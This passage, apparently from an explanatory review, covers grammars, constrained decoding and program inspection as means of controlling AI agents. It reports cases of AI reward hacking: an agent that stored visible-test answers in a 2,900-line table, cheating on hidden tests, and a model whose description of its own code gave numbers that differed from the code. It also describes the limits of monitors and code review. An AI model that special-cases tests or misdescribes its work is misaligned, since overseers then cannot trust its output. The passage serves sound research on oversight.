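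Developers also publish rates from training, but these can measure different behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gained reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes in a large group of coding tasks. Cheating here means getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, so the figure excludes special-casing.

### Larger programs and a 2,900-line lookup table

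A program can pass correct tests and still be wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as the written specification required. The researchers call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

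In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. The agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search compared programs only by the visible tests, so it ranked the table higher.

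A small grammar could have ruled out the table. With at most three `if`s, a program in the toy grammar for the rectangular room can store only four answers, while the compiler task had 46 visible tests. But a limit that strict would also rule out any real compiler. Richer grammars gave synthesis and repair tools more ways to fit the evidence wrongly, and a general-purpose language is the extreme case.

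Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination, which is closer to a lack of skill, so the gap doesn't measure how often special-casing occurred. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although project size predicted the gap only loosely.

When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

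### Masking what a model may write

When a language model acts directly, constrained decoding can make its output follow a grammar. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. The decoder sets the probability of each token that would break the grammar to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

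Suppose an agent in the corridor may output only `left` or `right`, and the model gives `left` a probability of 0.1, `right` 0.3 and all other tokens 0.6. Masking raises `left` to 0.25 and `right` to 0.75, so `right` is still three times as likely as `left`. Masking never changes the odds between two permitted tokens at a given step, so if `right` is more likely because of the wall, it will still be more likely after masking.

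The agent can reach either the coin or the wall through a sequence of `left` and `right`, so this grammar permits both policies. The grammar can guarantee that the agent never takes an unlisted action, which is valuable if that action is dangerous. But it can't exclude a goal that the agent can pursue using permitted actions.

Masking can also make an agent take an action that the model gave a very low probability. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, explain that the decoder checks only whether the next token is valid, not whether the model is likely to continue from it in a valid way. Suppose the grammar permits "stop" and "go left" but not "go right". The model starts with "go" 90 percent of the time and follows it with "right" 99 percent of the time. Whenever it starts with "go", the decoder blocks "right" and the agent goes left, which the model would have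 chosen less than 1 percent of the time without masking.

| Output | Model alone | Masked token by token | Rescaled over whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| go right | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| go left | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| stop | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

With ordinary masking, the agent goes left 90 percent of the time, although the model alone would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Rescaling over whole outputs avoids this, but Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly this way is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

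Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking an answer cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the grammar. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by the values of Z along its path, none of which exceeds 1, so the probability cannot fall. The example is consistent with this theorem, because if "stop" is correct, its probability is 0.1 with or without masking.

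For an agent, though, the kind of error matters as well as the number. Without masking, the software would reject "go right" as invalid, and the agent could wait or ask for help. Masking makes nearly all of the agent's commands valid, but most of them are wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a similar concern about small models that produce a wrong answer in a valid format.

### What masking costs

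Studies disagree about how much accuracy models lose and why. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on tasks including science, maths and logic questions. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when only asked for a format. With masking, however, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points below its free-form result on maths in XML, compared with 3 points below without masking.

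*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports a misleading result: Qwen's accuracy appeared to be only 27.2 percent because the test had cut off the model's reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues found that masking helped when they compared results under otherwise similar conditions. In one experiment, models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle, and masking applied only in a second step, which extracted the answer. Masking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points across six models. The masks also excluded answers that could not be right for the type of question.

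Qwen3-8B appears in all three studies, and the results for it are fairly close:

| Study | Change in accuracy from masking, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | −2.1 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | −1.2 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, answer only | +3.0 points |

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from which model is used and whether the mask also covers the reasoning. Designers would have to measure the loss in performance on the model they intend to use.

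Lee and colleagues report that letting a model reason freely before it gives a constrained answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. A strict output grammar can reduce what a model can compute, because the model uses the text it writes as working memory. The paper proposes putting a reasoning section before the part that must fit the original grammar.

This remedy weakens any argument that the grammar controls the agent's goal, because the model can choose the wall as its goal during its free reasoning and then express that choice in valid output. Restricting the reasoning too is risky. Nguyen and colleagues show that it can raise or lower accuracy depending on which lines of reasoning it removes, and that accuracy falls to zero if it removes every correct one. It also restricts only the text, not the calculations inside the network that produce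 it.

### Reading long programs

People can inspect a program in a way they cannot inspect a network, but inspection takes time. Verma and colleagues' acceleration program fits on three lines. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Someone reading 300 lines an hour would need 620 hours, or more than 15 working weeks, to read it once.

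That compiler had passed a standard suite of over 900 valid C test programs, but it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that gives a function too many arguments. It scored 97.8 percent on Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3 percent on their hidden tests, and this fault caused most of the gap. The hidden tests included invalid programs, so they revealed the fault without anyone having to read the code.

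*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found model-written code about as readable overall as human code, though with different problems. Program length and the way people work with the models may affect understanding more than the readability of individual lines. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), programmers who used coding agents understood the resulting code better if they reviewed each file than if they accepted changes automatically, but even those who reviewed each file understood less, on average, than people who used a chatbot. Agent users with shorter programs understood them better, although this correlation doesn't show that shortening a program would help.

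Reviewers may also put less effort into understanding code written by agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classified 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code as attempts to understand it, compared with 17 percent for agent-written code. The difference could also arise if the agent-written code was clearer.

A model's description of its own program can be wrong, so it is not a safe substitute for reading the code. peralice found cases where Fable 5.2's description gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences were enough to change what the solution did. Other models can help check the code, but they miss more in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' automated monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

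Another approach is to put the goal in a short, separate part of the program. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) starts with a long C program that plays Craftax, a game of survival, combat and crafting. It splits the program into a fixed "machine", which handles memory, navigation and other skills, and a short list of rules that determines the strategy. At each step the agent follows the first rule that applies. To give the agent a new goal, the language model rewrites only the rules.

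A person can read such a list, and designers could restrict it with a grammar. But the grammar's terms would be functions that the language model wrote, and one called `nearest_coin` could return the nearest wall, just as a coin detector can respond to a wall. The paper's check on the split would not reveal this, because it requires only that the original program and the divided one choose the same action at every step. A split that passes therefore keeps any proxy the original program follows.
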